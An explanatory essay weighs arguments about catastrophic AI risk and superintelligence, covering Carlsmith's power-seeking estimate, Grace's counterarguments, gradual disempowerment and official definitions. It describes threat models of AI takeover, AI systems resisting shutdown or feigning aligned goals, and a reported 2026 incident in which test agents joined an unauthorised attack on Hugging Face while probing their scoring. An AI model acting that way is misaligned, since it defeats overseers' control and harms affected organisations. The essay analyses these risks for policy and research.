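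The second row looks the least stable, because a machine that wanted more resources would also want to stop depending on people. The first is possible, but someone would have to deliberately build a machine with modest goals and prevent others from building machines that want more. If both fail, people's survival depends on whether the machine cares about them, and in what way. That is a problem of choosing goals and training, which the economics of trade can't solve.

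### A kind master

Suppose people succeed in giving a superintelligence good goals, and it looks after them generously. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many people would find that insulting even if the computers treated them very well.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom helps to explain why. Pettit, who writes in the republican tradition, holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them, whereas on a common view they are free as long as nobody interferes with them. One person dominates another if they *can* interfere in the other's choices as they please, whether or not they ever do. A slave with a gentle master is therefore unfree, because everything he enjoys depends on the master's mood.

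By this standard, even a benevolent superintelligence would be our master. It might ask what we wanted and then do it, but we couldn't make it listen if it stopped. In Pettit's theory, a government can have power over its citizens without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligence that could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so people would have good reason to flatter it.

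One possible reply is that engineers could build a machine that would never want to harm people. A republican would answer that we would still be safe only because of what it wanted. A constitution also works only as long as judges and soldiers want to uphold it, but a ruler who breaks one has to win over many independent people, while a single superintelligence would need no one else's agreement. Several superintelligences that could restrain one another on people's behalf might come closer to what Pettit requires, provided they didn't all have the same faults.

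How much it matters if people lose power to a superintelligence depends partly on what they would get in return. Someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a kind master who could cure it, and most people already depend on doctors and pilots whose decisions they can't judge. But they can change doctors, and a pilot's power ends when the plane lands. Handing all power to a superintelligence could be permanent, and people could drift into it by letting machines make more and more decisions. To keep people free, a superintelligence would have to let them refuse its help, even when it knew they were making a mistake.

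## Which arguments about AI risk depend on superintelligence

Whether a superintelligence would trade with people or keep them as pets matters only if someone can build one. Most arguments that AI is dangerous require only much weaker systems, and some require only systems that companies already sell, so doubting that superintelligence is possible does not rule out a catastrophe caused by AI. The table lists the main arguments by the least capable system each requires.

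| Argument | Least capable system it requires |
|---|---|
| A machine defeats humanity | A superintelligence, or something close to one |
| AI agents seek power over people | Agents that plan, understand power and beat the best people at some tasks that bring it |
| People gradually lose their influence | AI that can replace most human labour |
| People use AI to do harm | AI that makes a malicious person more effective |
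| AI agents do things nobody authorised | Agents that can act with little supervision |

### From superintelligence down to existing systems

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a more capable AI than any of the other arguments do. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The machine would have to win a conflict with all of humanity, including its armies, governments and companies, and a system only as clever as one brilliant person would probably lose. Because the claim is conditional, a proof that nobody can build a superintelligence wouldn't refute it, but would remove the reason to worry about it.

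Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. He considers systems that outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model includes the effects of gaining and keeping power. For example, they could work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if they tried to stop someone switching them off. AlphaGo makes plans but doesn't qualify, because its model covers only the Go board.

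Carlsmith says that such systems needn't be superintelligent, or even human-level at everything. He worries about them more than about ordinary accidents because they could work against attempts to stop them, whereas radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. He also admits that his criteria are loose enough to include some systems that might not threaten humanity even in large numbers.

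By late 2026 AI systems met part of this description. They could out-persuade champion debaters in text conversations and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But METR still found them weak at tasks that require judgement, and strategy requires a lot of judgement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine trying to take it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, so both have practical reasons to treat people tolerably. If AI did the work instead, those reasons would weaken. Some governments that live off oil revenue can already ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. The paper argues that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI.

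*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can then no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper classes the AI's competence in this scenario as "variable". That makes sense, because a company can replace its accountants with software that is merely adequate if it is cheaper.

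But the gradual disempowerment argument does require AI to be adequate at a great many things. If AI replaced only office workers, governments would still depend on everyone else. For people to permanently lose almost all their influence, AI would have to replace them in nearly every job, including policing and soldiering, and AI that could do that would be close to human level. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress that lasted long enough to make most people economically useless might well produce a superintelligence too. The difference between the two arguments matters only if machines can reach the human level but not go far beyond it. In that case people could still gradually lose their influence, but the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear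 would never exist.

Misuse requires much less capability than superintelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude, which was far from superintelligent, to try to break into about thirty organisations.

Agents have also done serious harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is good evidence that many agents can cooperate on something their developer never approved. It is weak evidence that they seek power for its own sake, because they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

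Arguments that assume less capable AI usually establish a risk of less harm. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, doesn't show that AI might kill everyone. Biological weapons are the main exception, because a system that helped someone make a dangerous virus might contribute to millions of deaths without being superhuman at anything.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to put a number on his argument by breaking it into six steps. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, then multiplied:

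0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

This came to a 5 per cent chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the estimate, he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The original figures are too old to use as a forecast, but they still show how much each step matters. The last column gives the total if the step in that row were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

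| Step | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070, at a price they can afford | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
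| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Raising feasibility from 65 per cent to certainty increases the estimated probability of catastrophe only from about 5 per cent to 8. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other figures could therefore see AI make astonishing progress and still think a catastrophe unlikely. If they kept feasibility at 65 per cent but became certain that safe systems are much harder to build and that power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had lost power, their estimate would rise to 32 per cent.

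Doubt about feasibility can make a bigger difference in the other direction. Cutting the 65 per cent to 10 would reduce the total to 0.8 per cent, though Carlsmith thought that anything below 10 would be strangely confident. That confidence is even harder to defend now that systems have some of the abilities he described. Doubting superintelligence isn't enough to justify it, because the first step of his argument doesn't require superintelligence.

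Superintelligence matters more later in the calculation. Many systems that meet Carlsmith's definition might do a lot of damage before people shut them down. Systems that could out-think every organisation trying to stop them would be much more likely to succeed. If the chance that power-seeking grows into permanent control were 80 per cent instead of 40, the total risk would double to about 10 per cent. So Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, but the risk is smaller without it.

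The July attack is relevant to the step about damage. Agents gained access in ways that their developer hadn't intended, but the damage was far less than $1 trillion and OpenAI contained them. It's debatable whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely, because it shows both that the behaviour is real and that people can get a warning before the damage is catastrophic.

The calculation may give too low a result, as any long chain of steps can, because people may give each step a modest probability without fully imagining that all the earlier ones have happened. Soares also objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, when safety may require many things to go right. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out other ways for people to lose control, such as gradual disempowerment, so someone could accept it and still think that the total risk from AI was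 much higher.

How to divide the argument into steps is partly a matter of choice. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate claims, which makes it easier to see that a system could have the wrong goals without trying to control anyone.

### Grace's counterarguments

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in a similar argument, which is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals will be disastrous for people, and that the systems will be able to take control. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable person.

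She doubts that useful systems have to pursue goals in a dangerous way. A program could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy reliably without looking for new ways to tidy, let alone seeking power. Buyers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. But developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that find their own methods, and judging by the agents of 2026, many have found those reasons persuasive.

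Grace also questions whether small errors in a machine's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that they could be, because a machine that valued everything people value except variety might create a future of one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terrible, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A machine that learned human values from examples might be just as unlikely to miss something so important.

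This is a good reason to expect machines to know what people value, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on those values, since a con artist may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. Grace accepts that a system might pretend to share its trainers' goals until it was free to pursue its own, and that its values could then be almost anything.

Her remaining objections concern power. Like Chollet, she thinks that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge rather than to individual brains. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as able as John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. People would also have their own AI tools, which would narrow the gap.

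These objections are strong when applied to one slightly superhuman machine, but much weaker when applied to a system that meets the DeepMind bar, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts working together. Grace herself thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over. Most of her objections about power would therefore not apply to superintelligence, but her objections about goals would, because greater ability doesn't make a machine's goals worse.

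Grace then applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. Few people conclude from this that corporations will destroy humanity, so the argument may be flawed. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, and says the argument about AI should then state this difference.

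Carlsmith points out that human abilities limit what corporations can do, and that human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to a corporation with no humans in it. Employees can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Grace's comparison of AI systems to corporations shows that imperfect goals and superhuman abilities aren't enough to make a system deadly. It also has to be able to do without people's cooperation.

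Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. That fits the gaps she identifies, most of which are about how large or how fast something would be rather than whether it could happen.

### Whether possibility is enough

Some people think these details matter less than the fact that a catastrophe might happen. Müller (2020) argues in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people who consider a runaway superintelligence very unlikely could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to justify discussing it. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can rule out a further acceleration of AI progress, and they call for a large research effort to prepare for one. These conclusions are modest, because discussion and preparation require little compared with what is at stake.

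Expensive precautions need a stronger argument. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a policy would remove a share *r* of the risk at a cost *C*. The policy is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is the probability that all eight billion people die, a policy that removes a tenth of that risk saves eight million lives on average when *p* is 1 per cent, but less than a thousandth of a life when *p* is one in a trillion. Showing only that the catastrophe is possible establishes that *p* is greater than zero, which is consistent with both probabilities.

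If the mere possibility of a catastrophe were enough to justify acting to prevent it, it would also justify absurd decisions. Yudkowsky imagined a mugger who threatens to harm an astronomical number of people by magic unless he gets five dollars. Nobody can be certain that he's lying, but people shouldn't pay him. Paying him might even cause the harm. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence might stop people from building the only machine that could have prevented some other catastrophe.

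Enthusiasts sometimes make the same mistake of treating a logical possibility as a good reason to take or avoid a large risk. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter, criticises the proposal to accept more climate damage now to build a superintelligence that will repair it. The chapter grants that a machine that could solve any soluble problem is logically possible. But nobody knows how to build one, and its answers might come too late for the climate.

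One advantage of precaution is that people who delay building a superintelligence can still build it later if it turns out to be safe, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But delay can also do harm, because people may die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

Precautions can be reasonable without proof. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, which is sensible because insurers know roughly how often houses burn. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence. Defenders of precaution can still argue that the risk is substantial, as Carlsmith does, but their case is only as good as the evidence for each step of the argument.

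### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates and don't want governments to rely on them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies that would work tolerably well in many possible futures. They especially oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that the restrictions would get harder to enforce as AI got cheaper, and would concentrate power. They also warn that if everyone depended on a few systems, one flaw could cause failures everywhere.

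They prefer resilience, which means making society better at limiting harm and recovering from it. Software companies can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Governments can require developers to report accidents, and can protect employees who reveal dangers. These measures would help against misuse and runaway agents whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the company disclosed it within days, and outside investigators later examined what had gone wrong.

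Resilience is a good response to a series of small harms, because society can recover from each one and learn from it. A superintelligence might cause a harm that allowed neither, such as human extinction. Defences can also stop a superintelligence only if there are some it can't get round.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the policies can conflict. Promoting competition and releasing AI models for anyone to use would increase resilience if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments should want accident reports whether or not they think superintelligence is feasible, but their policy on open models could depend on their answer. A government that thought it infeasible could encourage open models and deal with misuse as it arose, while one that thought it feasible would have a reason to be more careful about models that others could build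 on, even if the present ones were fairly safe.

Another complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Müller reports that some critics want an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI instead of the "big ethics" of extinction. This complaint is plausible because attention is limited, but experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, provide some evidence against it. Reading headlines about existential risks made participants more worried about those risks without making them less worried about present harms, which continued to concern them more. The experiments tested individuals' worries, though, and governments have fixed budgets and little time for legislation, so a government's attention to one problem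 could still reduce its attention to the other.

### What official texts mean by the word

Campaigners and governments now use "superintelligence" in very different ways. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

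The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the usual definition, but it doesn't specify whether the AI must outperform each person individually or everyone working together.

The text also lists the harms the signatories fear, which range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. Most of these don't require superintelligence. AI that was only as good as people, but cheaper, could make them economically obsolete without violating the proposed prohibition. The prohibition could still be worthwhile, but it covers only part of the danger its supporters describe.

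The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, focuses instead on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as current language models. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Readers can therefore take its account of misuse seriously without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Bengio also signed the statement, which is consistent with his work on the report because someone can want both a ban on future systems and better safeguards for existing ones.

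On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, its commitments concern what companies already do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main provisions, which apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced available. The companies agree to monitor their models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these controls work.

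After the summer's incidents, these are sensible precautions against misuse and unauthorised actions. They are also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. None of the quoted provisions deals specifically with a machine that could defeat its auditors.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that made the terminology much more confusing. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the new term has the same meaning in federal law as the old one for now. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Such systems already exist, probably including ordinary spam filters, so superintelligence in this sense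 is certainly possible.

The order gave a presidential adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. It doesn't change any statute or impose duties on companies. In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, which companies could challenge as compelled speech.

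The definition of superintelligence would matter a great deal if Congress tried to ban it. After Democrats won control of both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in the development of advanced AI, and a new federal department to regulate it. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the related bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are still in committee. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and last until a federal safety review was in place.

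Officials can check a limit on computing far more easily than they can check whether a machine outperforms everyone at nearly everything, but the limit measures something different. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover even models no larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A low limit makes sense if the aim is to control misuse and runaway agents, or to leave a wide margin of safety before superintelligence. But if the aim is to stop only superintelligence, a low limit would also stop many systems that nobody thinks are superintelligent.
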